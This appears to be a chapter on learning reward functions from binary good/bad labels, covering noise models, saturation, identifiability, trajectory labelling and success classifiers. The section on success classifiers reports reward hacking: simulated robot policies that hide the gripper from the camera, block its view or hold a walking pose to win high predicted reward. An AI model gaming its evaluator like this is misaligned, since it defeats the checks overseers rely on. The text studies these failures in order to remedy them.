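One threshold can reveal more if behaviours share features that the agent can measure. Suppose the owner of the coffee robot judges a delivery by adding a penalty for each second and another for each millilitre spilled. She accepts a ten-second delivery with up to 15 millilitres spilled and a twenty-second delivery with up to 10. Two seconds must then carry the same penalty as one millilitre, and the robot can use this to rank deliveries that she marked good. *High Dimensional Statistical Estimation under Uniformly Dithered One-bit Quantization* (2022) describes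 the general version, in which noiseless yes/no answers about suitably varied combinations of features can determine the ratios between the features' weights, though not their overall size. All of this depends on the owner adding up penalties this way.

### What inconsistency reveals

People are not perfectly consistent, and this helps reveal their preferences. If we set β = 1 in Jeon and colleagues' model and replace the expected trajectory's return with a fixed threshold t, an answer with reward r gets a "good" label with probability σ(r − t).

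| Answer | Reward | Reward minus threshold | Approval rate | Log-odds of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0 | −0.5 | 38% | −0.5 |
| Correct | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.5 |
| Thorough | 3 | 2.5 | 92% | 2.5 |

The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), the inverse of the logistic function. For the thorough answer, log(0.924/0.076) = 2.5. Each entry in the last column equals r − t, so the agent can subtract one entry from another to get the differences in reward, 1 and 2, without knowing the threshold. The labels reveal these differences because the labeller is inconsistent and disagrees with herself more often about answers close to her threshold. If she were consistent, her labels would only divide the answers into two classes.

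One label per answer doesn't give the agent the approval rates it needs, so in practice a reward model has to estimate them by pooling labels from many similar answers.

Davenport, Plan and colleagues (2012) proved in *1-Bit Matrix Completion* that such pooling can work. They considered a table with a row for each person and a column for each film, with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in a few of the cells. The task is to recover the number behind every cell, including the empty ones, assuming that people's tastes depend on a few common factors. This is impossible with noiseless labels, even if every cell is filled and there is only one factor. In that case, the number behind each cell is the product of a number for the person and a number for the film, and any other numbers with the same signs produce the same labels.

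The problem becomes solvable when the distribution of the noise is known. For d people, d films and k factors, a number of labels proportional to k × d is enough for an accurate estimate, provided the values behind the cells aren't too extreme. When the noise is about as large as those values, a single bit is almost as useful as the noisy number. Davenport and colleagues also tried their method on real film ratings from 1 to 5. With each rating reduced to one bit, it still did significantly better than a standard method that had the full ratings. One weakness of standard methods is that they take a 5 literally, although the viewer might have given a 7 if the scale had allowed it.

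### The shape and size of the noise

The table of log-odds depends on two assumptions about the noise, one of which concerns its size. A person with rewards of 0, 2 and 6, a threshold of 1 and half the reliability (β = 0.5) would produce the same approval rates of 38%, 62% and 92%. If the agent doesn't know β, it can infer that the step from correct to thorough is twice the step from vague to correct, but not how large either step is. The missing scale doesn't affect which answer is best, but it matters when training weighs the reward against something else, such as a penalty for drifting away from the reference model.

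The other assumption is about the shape of the noise, and getting it wrong can do more damage. Suppose the labeller usually overrates an answer by 1 but underrates it by 4 the other 20% of the time, so that her errors average zero. The vague answer is worth 0 and her threshold is 0.5, so she should reject it, but she approves it 80% of the time. She approves the correct answer and the thorough answer just as often, so an agent that assumes logistic noise would conclude that all three are equally good and well above her threshold.

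In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) point out that choices between two options reveal nothing about preferences unless we make assumptions about the noise, and that suitable assumptions can make the choices seem to reveal anything. We can't check these assumptions directly, because we don't observe utilities, the economists' term for the numbers behind a choice. The paper mentions a study by Buschena and Zilberman (2000) in which the theory of choice that best fitted the same data depended on the assumption about noise. To rank answers by reward, it is enough to make the weaker assumption that the noise has the same distribution for every answer. A higher approval rate then means a higher reward, whatever the shape of that distribution.

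Response times can replace some of these assumptions, because people decide faster when the options are further apart. In the example, the labeller rejects the vague answer quickly, when it seems 4.5 below her threshold, and approves it slowly, when it seems only 0.5 above. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove a test based on this pattern. If someone chooses x over y with probability p, then x has at least as high a utility as y if, at every time t, the share of y choices made by t is at most p/(1 − p) times the share of x choices made by t. Here x is the answer, y is the threshold and p/(1 − p) is 0.8/0.2 = 4. All the rejections come before the first approval, so the test fails, and an observer would not conclude that the answer exceeds the threshold. For a chatbot, the time before a click also includes the time it takes to read the answer, which would make response times a less precise measure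 of preference.

Engineers who measure signals with one bit have another solution, called dithering, in which they deliberately vary the threshold at random. *Matrix Completion from One-Bit Dither Samples* (2023) recommends this over relying on natural noise, which the experimenter doesn't control. With human labels, one would have to tell people to be stricter or more lenient and hope they shift their threshold by the right amount. One could instead show them a reference answer to beat and change it from time to time, but then they would be making pairwise comparisons.

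### Saturation

Labels from a person who approves almost everything provide little information about their preferences. Under the logistic model, the information that one label provides about an answer's reward is p(1 − p), where p is the approval rate. This is also the slope of the logistic curve, which is how fast the approval rate changes with the reward. It peaks at 0.25, when the answer's reward is exactly at the threshold.

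| Distance above the threshold | Approval rate p | Information p(1 − p) | Labels needed to estimate the reward to within about 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.235 | 430 |
| 2.5 | 92% | 0.070 | 1,400 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 15,000 |

The last column is based on the standard error after n labels, which is about 1/√(n p(1 − p)). One label on an answer half a unit above the threshold gives about as much information as 35 labels on an answer five units above it. Training tends to cause this saturation because a model's outputs move away from the threshold as it improves.

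The theorem about the table of films contains the same quantity. In the logistic case, the bound on the average squared error grows with 1/(p(1 − p)) for the most extreme value the table may contain. This factor is about 4 for a value of 0.5, 14 for 2.5 and 150 for 5. Davenport and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth, although their lower bound grows with only half the exponent. In a version of the model with normally distributed noise, adding noise improves the bound as long as the noise is small compared with the values.

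A "bad" label on an answer five units above the threshold is rare but very informative. An ordinary logistic fit gives it a probability of only 0.7%, so the label changes the fit a lot. In KTO, by contrast, which trains language models on desirable and undesirable outputs, the size of the update contains the factor σ(βz)(1 − σ(βz)), where z is the distance between the reward implied by the model and the reference point, and β controls how fast the value levels off. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that the update shrinks to zero as the implied reward becomes extreme, whether or not the label agrees with it. They see this as protection against mislabelled data, but warn that KTO may also ignore examples that are hard to learn but necessary.

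Pairwise comparisons also saturate, but this happens when the two outputs are far apart in value, regardless of how far both are from the threshold. If two answers are 5 and 5.5 above the threshold, measuring the difference between them to within about 0.1 would take some 40,000 labels on each answer, but only about 430 comparisons. If the answers have values of 0 and 1 and the threshold is 0.5, it would take about 850 labels on each, compared with 510 comparisons. Each comparison requires reading two answers, so in this second example a person would read 1,700 answers to label them and 1,020 to compare them. Comparisons are therefore far more efficient than labels for a model that is already good, but only moderately more efficient for one whose answers lie around the threshold.

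### Levels across prompts

Adding a constant to every reward changes labels but not comparisons. If two answers to the same prompt have rewards of 0 and 1 and the threshold is 0.5, adding 2 to both rewards raises the first answer's approval rate from 38% to 82% and the second's from 62% to 92%.

Ethayarajh and colleagues prove this in general. Let h(x) be any number that depends only on the prompt x, and add it to the reward of every answer to that prompt. Comparisons stay the same, and so does the best policy. If training maximises reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model, the best policy is

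π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where β is now the strength of the penalty and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding h(x) multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(h(x)/β), so the fraction stays the same. But the value that a person gets from an answer, which they model as a logistic function of the reward minus a reference point, changes unless h(x) is zero. They conclude that a model can fit people's comparisons perfectly without maximising how satisfied people are.

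The proof holds the reference point fixed when the reward changes, but a person may expect more of the chatbot on easy questions. If her threshold also rises by 2, the approval rates return to 38% and 62%, as they were before the change. Labels depend only on r − t, so we cannot tell from them whether a prompt has better answers or a more lenient judge.

Labels let a developer compare different prompts if the threshold is stable. For example, the developer can find that even the best answers to questions about tax law usually get a "bad" mark, and the chatbot could then refer such questions to a person. But if the threshold drifts, an agent that assumes it is fixed will mistake the drift for a change in the answer's value. When someone's threshold rises from 0.5 on Monday to 1.5 on Friday, their probability of approving an answer worth 1 falls from 62% to 38%, and the agent will conclude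 that the answer has become one unit worse. In an experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues, people training virtual dogs judged the same step differently after seeing a different dog, which suggests that such drift is common.

### Fitting single values or differences

A developer who has a numerical score for every answer can similarly train a reward model to predict either each score or the difference between two scores for the same prompt. *Pointwise or Pairwise* compares these methods mathematically, assuming that the average score of answer a to prompt x is f(x, a) + b(x). The reward model can represent f, which contains the differences between answers, but b can be any shift that depends only on the prompt. For example, a scorer might give two extra points to every answer to prompts about a favourite topic.

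A model that fits the scores directly may distort f to make up for a shift it can't represent. The bound on its error then contains a term that doesn't vanish with more data. Fitting differences between scores cancels the shift, so the error bound for that method has no such term. The paper also constructs a case in which direct fitting fails, while fitting differences finds the best action with probability approaching 1 as the number of prompts grows.

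Direct fitting can do better than fitting differences when there is no troublesome shift. Differences are informative only if the answers to the same prompt differ in quality, so a model that nearly always gives similar answers produces few useful pairs. Direct fitting can also learn from a good answer to one prompt and a bad answer to another. In a simulation with 200 contexts and eight sampled actions for each, most of the actions in a context came from the same side of the one coordinate that mattered. Without a shift, direct fitting did better in all eight repetitions at every setting that included any actions from the other side. When those actions made up 2% of the sample, fitting differences became the better method as the shift grew.

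In a test with language models, both methods learned from scored answers to 800 prompts and then chose among answers to 200 new ones. The scores came from three existing reward models. With at least 64 scored answers per prompt, fitting differences led to significantly lower regret, which is the reward lost by not choosing the best answer. With 512, it reduced regret by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% for the three reward models. Few developers collect 512 human judgments for one prompt, but a program can easily score that many answers.

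The theory covers numerical rewards and squared errors, and the paper leaves the logistic case open. The result doesn't carry over directly to binary labels, because subtracting approval rates doesn't cancel a shift. In the example above, the two answers' approval rates differed by 24 percentage points before the shift and by 11 after it, while the difference in log-odds stayed the same. A similar trade-off still seems likely, because a threshold that varies from prompt to prompt acts like the shift b(x).

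### When "good" means "optimal"

Some methods assume that a label says whether an action is the best one available, as Advise does. Unlimited labels of this kind identify the best action in every state. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions remain possible at that point. A reward function R fits if one can assign a number Ψ(s) to each state such that, for every action,

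E[R(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for the optimal actions and no others. Here s′ is the state after the action, and Ψ plays the role of the value of a state under the best policy.

The coffee robot makes one decision, so Ψ(s′) is 0 once it has delivered the cup. The condition then requires only that the wall route's reward equals Ψ(s) and that the other two rewards are lower. The original rewards of 3, 2 and −2 for the wall, rug and laptop routes fit, but so do 3, −100 and 2.9, which would make slopping coffee on the rug a catastrophe and spilling it on a laptop almost harmless. The trainer's mistakes don't help to show how bad an action is, as they did with the threshold, because Advise models the trainer as mislabelling every action with the same probability.

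Skalse and colleagues show that what comparisons reveal depends on the kind of noise in them. Noiseless comparisons of trajectories reveal only an order. If people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model with a known β, unlimited comparisons of whole trajectories from the same starting state also reveal the differences in return. If people can also compare fragments of trajectories, including fragments with no steps, their choices determine the reward of every possible step. The empty fragment has a return of zero, so comparing a step with it is equivalent to giving the step a binary label with a threshold of zero. These comparisons determine the level of reward, which ordinary comparisons leave out.

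An agent often doesn't need to identify which remaining reward function is right. If they all have the same optimal policy, it can pick any of them and still act optimally. The robot takes the wall route whether the rewards are 3, 2 and −2 or 3, −100 and 2.9. So an agent can learn a policy from data that are too ambiguous to determine a reward.

The argument has two exceptions that matter for binary labels. One is that knowing the order of all trajectories isn't always enough to choose between them when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the wall route is closed and the robot must choose between the rug route and a shortcut that ends as well as the wall route 70% of the time and as badly as the laptop route 30% of the time. If the wall, rug and laptop routes have rewards of 3, 2 and −2, the shortcut is worth 1.5 on average and the robot should take the rug route. If the rewards are 3, 2 and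 1.9, the order is the same, but the shortcut is worth 2.67 on average and the robot should take it. Labels from many consistent people with different thresholds would provide only the order, so the robot could not use them to tell which route is better.

The other exception is a change in the environment. Suppose the wall route keeps the cup level 90% of the time and slops 10% of the time, and the data determine only its average reward, which is 2. The reward might be 3 for a level cup and −7 for slopping, or 1 for a level cup and 11 for slopping. Both average 2, so the difference doesn't matter in the original environment. But if someone polishes the floor and the robot starts to slop half of the time, the route's average reward becomes −2 under the first reward function and 6 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for data of this kind, the learned reward can take any value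 wherever the new environment behaves differently from the old one. The proof requires rewards that depend on the resulting state, as they do here. All of their results also assume unlimited data and people whose behaviour matches the model exactly.

Some analyses classify data as either sufficient for a purpose or not. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) measure how much loss could result from not knowing which of the reward functions that fit the feedback is correct. Most existing methods pick one of these functions arbitrarily and act as if it were correct. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the action or policy whose worst-case loss over the whole set is smallest, and they call that loss the uninformativeness of the feedback for the purpose in question.

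In the coffee robot example, suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the robot knows only that the wall route is best. Their measure of uninformativeness is 0 as long as that route is open. If it closes, the robot can't tell which of the other two routes is better, and it could lose up to 1 by choosing the wrong one. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 0.5, the lowest possible, so the uninformativeness is 0.5. Now suppose the owner has also marked the rug route good and the laptop route bad, using one fixed threshold. The rug route must then be the better of the two, and the uninformativeness returns to 0. Here, these two threshold labels help the robot more than any number of labels that only identify the best route.

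This calculation is easy with three routes but much harder in large problems. Lazzati and Metelli provide an efficient algorithm, Rob-ReL, for one type of task, estimating how strongly someone prefers one policy to another.

### What yes/no decisions reveal about the cost of mistakes

In all of these cases, the observer wanted to know how far a behaviour lies from the threshold. Sometimes the observer wants to know the threshold itself. For example, an emergency room doctor must sometimes decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack when the evidence is unclear. Her yes/no decisions show how she weighs treating a healthy patient against missing a heart attack. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) analyses this kind of inference, known as inverse decision theory.

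Let q be the probability that the patient is having a heart attack, given what the doctor knows. Let c be the cost of treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 − c the cost of failing to treat someone who is. A single number is enough, because only the relative size of the two costs affects her decision. If she treats, her expected cost is (1 − q)c. If she doesn't, it is q(1 − c). Treating is at least as good when (1 − q)c ≤ q(1 − c), which simplifies to

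q ≥ c.

A doctor who considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment has c = 0.1 and treats everyone with a risk of at least 10%. If an observer instead sees her treat a patient with a risk of 12% but not one with a risk of 8%, he can infer that c lies between 0.08 and 0.12, so she considers a missed heart attack between about 7 and 12 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Similarly, someone who labels a program as correct only when she is at least 95% sure considers a wrong approval 19 times as bad as a wrong rejection.

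Unlike the person with the kettle, the doctor can be perfectly consistent and still reveal a number. The observer already knows where each patient lies on the scale of risk and only has to find the point where her decisions change. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the estimate of c is within ε of the true value with a probability of at least 1 − δ if the number of decisions m satisfies

m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p_c ε).

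Here p_c measures how common patients close to the threshold are. If every level of risk is equally common, p_c is 1, and the observer needs 185 decisions to estimate c to within 0.02 with 95% confidence. If such patients are a fifth as common, she needs 923. No method can reduce the number of decisions needed by more than a constant factor.

If every case is clear, p_c is 0 and no number of decisions is enough to learn the preferences behind them. All doctors treat a patient who is certainly having a heart attack and send home one who certainly isn't, whatever their priorities. Laidlaw and Russell therefore conclude that uncertainty makes preferences easier to learn. A developer who wants to find out how labellers weigh the two kinds of error needs to give them borderline cases.

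The result also covers some doctors who don't decide optimally. If the observer knows that a doctor considers only blood pressure and heart rate, he can calculate the risk from those two measurements and apply the same formula. If he doesn't know which information she uses, he may still be able to recover c, but the number of decisions guaranteed to be enough grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. He can also estimate c separately for patients with and without insurance to check whether she applies the same standard to both.

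The observer needs accurate probabilities for all of this. He must also assume that the doctor minimises her expected loss, which people don't always do, and that she judges the risk as he does. If she treats everyone whose risk she estimates at 30% or more, but overestimates every risk threefold, her decisions are identical to those of a well-calibrated doctor with a threshold of 10%.

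## Learning a reward function from labelled trajectories

The emergency room doctor decides on one treatment at a time, and the observer knows each patient's risk. A coffee robot makes hundreds of small movements on its way to the table, but its owner labels only the whole delivery. To plan a better delivery, the robot needs a reward for each step, including steps that nobody has labelled.

### The basic procedure

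The standard way to learn such a reward function has five stages.

1. The agent produces some trajectories, and a person marks each one good or bad.
2. The developer picks a function r(s, a) with adjustable parameters, often a neural network, that gives every step a reward. The model is P(good) = σ(R̂), where R̂ is the sum of the step rewards.
3. An optimiser adjusts the parameters to make the observed labels as probable as possible.
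4. A reinforcement learning algorithm searches for a policy that collects a high total of the fitted reward.
5. The person labels some of the new policy's trajectories, and the developer fits the function again.

The model has no threshold because the fitted rewards can account for one. If the owner's threshold is 2 and every delivery starts with lifting the cup, fitting can lower the reward for lifting the cup by 2 points.

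In stage 3, the loss is −log σ(R̂) for a "good" label and −log(1 − σ(R̂)) for a "bad" one. If the fitted rewards for a rug delivery add up to 2, the model predicts an 88% chance of approval. The loss is 0.13 for a "good" label and 2.13 for a "bad" one, so a "bad" label changes the fit much more. If a step occurs only in approved trajectories, a higher reward for it always makes the labels more probable, so its fitted value would grow without limit. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty for large parameters.

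### One label for many steps

Suppose each step has its own adjustable reward. After each label, the optimiser changes the reward of every step in the trajectory in proportion to y − σ(R̂), where y is 1 for "good" and 0 for "bad". If the owner marks the rug delivery bad, the rewards for lifting the cup, crossing the rug and handing over the cup all fall by the same amount. Working out which step caused the bad label is called the credit assignment problem.

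Labels on other trajectories can help show which behaviour the owner likes or minds. If all rewards start at 0, the model gives every trajectory a 50% chance of being labelled good, and each label raises or lowers the rewards for the behaviour in its trajectory by the same amount. Suppose the owner marks a delivery along the wall good and one over the laptop bad. Both include lifting the cup, so the changes to the reward for lifting it cancel out, while following the wall gains reward and passing over the laptop loses it. But if the robot always spills when it crosses the rug and never spills elsewhere, no number of labels can show which of the two the owner minds.

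*Binary Reward Labeling* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) derives the best fit to comparison data in the extreme case where no two trajectories share a step. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the best fit gives +1 to every step of the preferred trajectory and −1 to every step of the rejected one. Raising the reward of any step in the preferred trajectory makes the observed choice more probable, and no other comparison involves that step. The same reasoning applies to trajectories labelled good or bad. Every step in a trajectory then gets the same reward, so any distinction between steps has to come from overlapping trajectories or from a neural network that gives similar steps similar rewards.

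Xu, Zhu and colleagues passed these crude step labels to standard offline algorithms, which learn only from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. In many benchmark tests, the resulting policies performed about as well as policies trained on the true rewards. When a step occurs in both preferred and rejected trajectories, it receives +1 in some places and −1 in others, so its average label partly reflects how much it contributed to the outcome.

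Adding up rewards computed from each step alone also assumes that a step is worth the same whatever happened before it. But fetching a cloth, for example, is useful only after a spill. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) drops this assumption. In multiple-instance learning, each label belongs to a "bag" of items rather than to a single item. Here the trajectory is the bag and its steps are the items. A neural network reads the steps in order and updates an internal memory after each one. It computes each step's reward from the step and the memory, then adds up the rewards.

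In one test, an agent earns points in a treasure zone only if it has already collected a key, but its state contains just its position. A model that scores each position separately can't represent this rule. The networks with memory could, and the agent received their memory as part of its state so that it could learn when to go for the key. Across five such tasks, agents trained this way could match or beat agents with access to the true rewards and the hidden information. An older design scored the whole trajectory and treated the change in score after each step as that step's reward. It often gave poor step rewards because training never used them directly. The labels in these tests were numerical totals computed by a program. The same networks could learn from binary labels if a logistic function were applied to the sum of the predicted step rewards, but they would probably need many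 more trajectories.

The labeller can also supply some of the missing detail. In *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, Cui and Niekum (2018) propose an interface in which the robot shows a trajectory and the user marks the points where it changes from good to bad or back, then labels each stretch. On small grids, trajectories of eight steps needed two marks on average, so a few marks produced eight step labels. Cui and Niekum take "good" to mean that every action in the stretch was optimal and "bad" to mean that none was. A program that knew the best policy did all the labelling. In some tests they added noise to its feedback, at rates of up to 40%, and found that the algorithm could do better under heavy noise if it placed less confidence in each label. A person's mistakes may follow a pattern, though. She might mark only the moment when the coffee spilled and overlook the sharp turn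 that caused it.

### Maximising approval or maximising reward

*On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent that receives a single binary label at the end of each episode, a run of fixed length. The probability of a "good" label is a logistic function of the trajectory's features, and the agent tries to get as many "good" labels as possible. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) also uses a logistic model, but its agent uses the labels to infer the rewards and maximises the expected total reward.

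Maximising expected reward and maximising the probability of approval can favour different policies. Suppose one policy always earns a total reward of 1, and another earns 4 half of the time and −1 the other half. The second policy has the higher mean reward, 1.5, so an agent that maximises expected reward chooses it. But a labeller approves a total of 1 with a probability of 73%, a total of 4 with 98% and a total of −1 with 27%. The second policy is therefore approved only 63% of the time, and an agent that maximises approval chooses the first.

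Maximising approval makes sense when the label is the goal itself, as in Chatterji and colleagues' example of a robot folding clothes, which are either properly folded or not. It makes less sense when the label is one person's noisy judgement of something that comes in degrees. The approval rate barely rises between a total of 4 and 8, so an agent that maximises approval gains little by aiming for the 8, even if the owner would be much happier with it.

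Maximising the chance of approval also makes the best policy more complicated. Suppose the choice between the sure 1 and the gamble comes up in the second half of an episode. If the agent is already 4 points ahead, the sure option gives a 99.3% chance of approval and the gamble 97.6%. If it is 4 points behind, the sure option gives 5% and the gamble 25%. The agent should therefore play safe when ahead and gamble when behind, although it may be in the same state both times. This means the best policy for approval can depend on the whole history of the episode, whereas the best policy for reward needs only the current state and the number of steps left.

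Chatterji and colleagues prove that an agent can learn even from such sparse labels. Their algorithm fits the logistic model, then adds a bonus to trajectories it has little data on, so that the agent tries them. Its regret, the expected number of approvals it loses compared with the best policy, grows with the square root of the number of episodes. The average loss per episode is therefore about a tenth as large after 10,000 episodes as after 100. Finding the policy with the highest estimate can take too much computation, because the policy may depend on the history. Chatterji and colleagues also give a version that is efficient under extra assumptions about the task, but its regret grows faster.

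### How much behaviour one label should cover

The regret bound also grows when approval rates can approach 0% or 100%, the saturation described earlier. Du and colleagues show how serious this becomes in long episodes. They divide an episode of H steps into m equal-length segments. The labeller approves each segment with probability σ(sum of its rewards), where each step's reward lies between −r_max and r_max. Their algorithm's regret bound contains the factor exp(H·r_max/2m). The numbers below are for an episode of 20 steps with r_max = 0.5.

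| Segments m | Steps per segment | Largest possible total | Approval rate at that total | exp(H·r_max/2m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 99.995% | 148 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 99.3% | 12 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 88% | 2.7 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 1.3 |

Going from one label per episode to five reduces the factor from 148 to 2.7. The number of episodes needed to reach a given average regret grows with the square of the factor, so here the extra labels save far more work than they add. Cutting the episode into single steps has little further benefit.

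Du and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid the exponential growth. Their proof uses a task in which the best action leads to the maximum reward at every later step and the other actions lead to slightly less. Over a long segment, the labeller approves almost every time whichever action was taken, so the labels hardly distinguish the actions. In simulations with episodes of 100 steps, regret fell steeply as the number of segments per episode increased, which agreed with the theory.

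If the labeller reports the total reward of each segment, with some noise, instead of a binary label, the number of segments has almost no effect on regret. More segments provide more observations, but each covers less of the episode, and the two effects cancel out. So in this model, long trajectories are hard to learn from mainly because the total is reduced to one bit, rather than because many steps are added together.

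The exponential factor also depends on the labeller's threshold staying at zero however long the segment is. If an owner instead compared each delivery with a typical one, the totals would be closer to her threshold, and the robot would learn more from one label per delivery. The labeller has to judge short segments without seeing what follows, a drawback that the theory leaves out. TAMER, which learns from feedback on individual actions, has the same drawback.

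### Success classifiers

In robotics, a label often covers only the outcome, such as whether a mug ended up on its coaster. A developer can train a classifier on images of successes and failures and use its output as the reward. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, give the robot a reward of log p at each step, where p is the predicted probability that the current image shows a success. This reward often rises smoothly as the robot approaches the goal, so the robot is rewarded for getting closer even before it has ever succeeded.

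Adding logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the total reward is high only when success is likely at every step. That suits a task such as keeping a cup level. For tasks where one success is enough, such as reaching a table, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) derive a separate objective in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*. They compared the two objectives on a simulated arm that had to throw a block at a target. The block's average distance from the target was about the same, 0.61 with the one-success objective and 0.59 with the every-step objective, but its closest approach was 0.25 with the former and 0.36 with the latter.

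The main weakness of a success classifier is that the policy learns to trigger false positives. Even if the classifier mistakes only one failed image in a thousand for a success, a robot that collects 100,000 images during training could encounter a hundred such mistakes. Each one brings a high reward, so reinforcement learning makes the behaviour that led to it more common. The policy can also reach situations unlike anything in the classifier's training images, where the error rate may be much higher.

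*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) reports the same failure in simulation, with reward models trained on numerical scores rather than binary labels. A robot arm that was supposed to lift an object moved its gripper out of the camera's view and dropped the object, but the model still predicted a high reward. An arm that was supposed to stack cubes blocked the camera's view of all the objects. A two-legged walker held a walking pose without moving.

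One remedy is to collect new labels on the policy's own behaviour. Singh and colleagues had their robot regularly pick the image from its recent experience with the highest predicted probability of success and ask the user whether it showed a success. They found that the more common rule in machine learning, asking about the image the classifier is least sure of, did not work very well. The policy seeks out states with high predictions, so the most damaging mistakes are false positives, which occur only among images rated as successes.

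Fu and colleagues' method, VICE, needs no labels beyond a set of successful examples. It keeps retraining the classifier to distinguish these examples from what the current policy does. If the policy reaches a state that the classifier mistakes for success, the images collected there become negative examples, and the reward for going there falls. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to crawl to a goal three metres away. With a fixed classifier, trained on successes and on states visited by a random policy, the robot ended at an average distance of 2.71 from the goal. With VICE, the average was 0.64. VICE also did better than a true reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere, which gave an average of 1.61. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the learned reward guiding the robot before it reaches the goal.

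VICE needed between 500 and 10,000 successful examples for each simulated task. Singh and colleagues reduced this to 80 images per task on a real robot arm by combining an adapted version of VICE with questions to the user. The arm had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book into a gap on a shelf. The user answered 25, 50 and 75 questions for these tasks respectively, and training took between one and a half and four hours. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

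| Task | Fixed classifier | Questions only | VICE only | VICE and questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Draping a cloth | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shelving a book | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The fixed classifier failed at all three tasks, and a few dozen yes/no answers made the difference between failure and success in two of them. These are old results from small networks that learned each task from scratch, so they don't show how often a large modern classifier makes mistakes that a policy can exploit. A developer can also have a supervisor mark each attempt instead of using a classifier, as Physical Intelligence did with its screw-installing robots in 2026. This removes the classifier's false positives, but someone has to watch every attempt.

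### Learning from successes alone

VICE treats everything the policy does as a negative example, which becomes a problem once the policy starts to succeed. If the robot puts the mug on the coaster, the classifier has to separate the robot's successes from the user's examples, and may use irrelevant details such as the lighting to do so. Xu and Denil observed this in a closely related method that learns from demonstrations. As a simulated arm got better at lifting an object, the classifier still recognised the demonstrations it had trained on but accepted fewer and fewer new ones.

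They propose treating the policy's behaviour as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. This approach, called positive-unlabelled learning, requires an estimate of η, the share of successes in the mixture. Suppose η is 30%, and the classifier accepts 90% of the known successes and 40% of the policy's images. Out of 100 of the policy's images, about 30 are successes, and the classifier should accept 27 of them. It accepts 40 images in total, so the other 13 must come from the 70 failures. This gives an estimated false positive rate of about 19% without any labelled failures.

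The training loss uses the same subtraction:

(1 − η) × loss on failures = loss on unlabelled data − η × loss on successes,

where both terms on the right are the losses the classifier would have if all those examples were failures. Adding η times the ordinary loss on the successes gives a complete training objective. A flexible neural network can overfit until the estimated loss on failures becomes negative, which is impossible for a real loss. Xu and Denil therefore use a version that stops this estimate from falling much below zero.

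With this change, the classifier continued to accept all the new demonstrations throughout training. The arm learned to lift the object almost as well as the expert. On the harder task of stacking cubes, it did much better than with the original method but did not match the expert. The results depend on η, because the classifier labels nearly everything a failure if η is too low and nearly everything a success if it is too high. The true share of successes rises as the policy improves, but Xu and Denil kept η fixed and found the best value, 0.5, by trial and error. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) applies the same formula to recorded trajectories and also sets η to 0.5 throughout.

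Xu and Denil use the same method to detect where a reward model is unreliable. The positive examples are the states the reward model was trained on, and the unlabelled examples are the states the policy visits. A second classifier learns to recognise states where the reward model can be trusted, and the robot gets no reward in any other state. In the lifting task, this cut off the reward as soon as the gripper left the camera's view, and the resulting policy was about as good as one trained on the true reward. However, the method could also withhold reward from a good solution that looks unlike anything in the training data.

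### Choosing what to ask about

Asking about the most promising image catches false positives, but other questions may reveal more about what the user wants. A natural alternative is to ask the question whose answer the agent expects to change its beliefs about the reward function the most.

The robot in the earlier example gives even odds to whether its owner minds slopping. If she expects the wall route, she approves a rug delivery with a probability of 27% if she minds and 73% if she doesn't. The robot can't predict her answer, which would provide about 0.16 bits of information on whether she minds. If she expects the rug route instead, her answer is equally hard to predict but, as explained earlier, provides no information. A robot that simply asked about the deliveries with the least predictable labels would waste questions on cases like the second.

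Cui and Niekum apply the criterion to whole trajectories. Their algorithm keeps a sample of reward functions that fit the labels so far and computes the best policy for each. It takes candidate trajectories from these policies and shows the user the one with the highest expected information gain. A trajectory assembled from the most informative single actions might have the robot moving back and forth for no apparent reason, which would be hard to judge. In simulations, the agent learned much faster from the selected trajectories than from random ones. A rival method that asked for demonstrations in uncertain states learned more from each round at first. But it learned less for the same amount of user effort, if placing one mark on a trajectory takes as much work as demonstrating one action.

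A robot can also choose which type of feedback to request. Callaghan (2024) investigates an agent that selects among demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and binary critiques to gain as much information as possible. Since a demonstration usually takes more effort than a yes/no answer, the agent would need to weigh information against the user's time.

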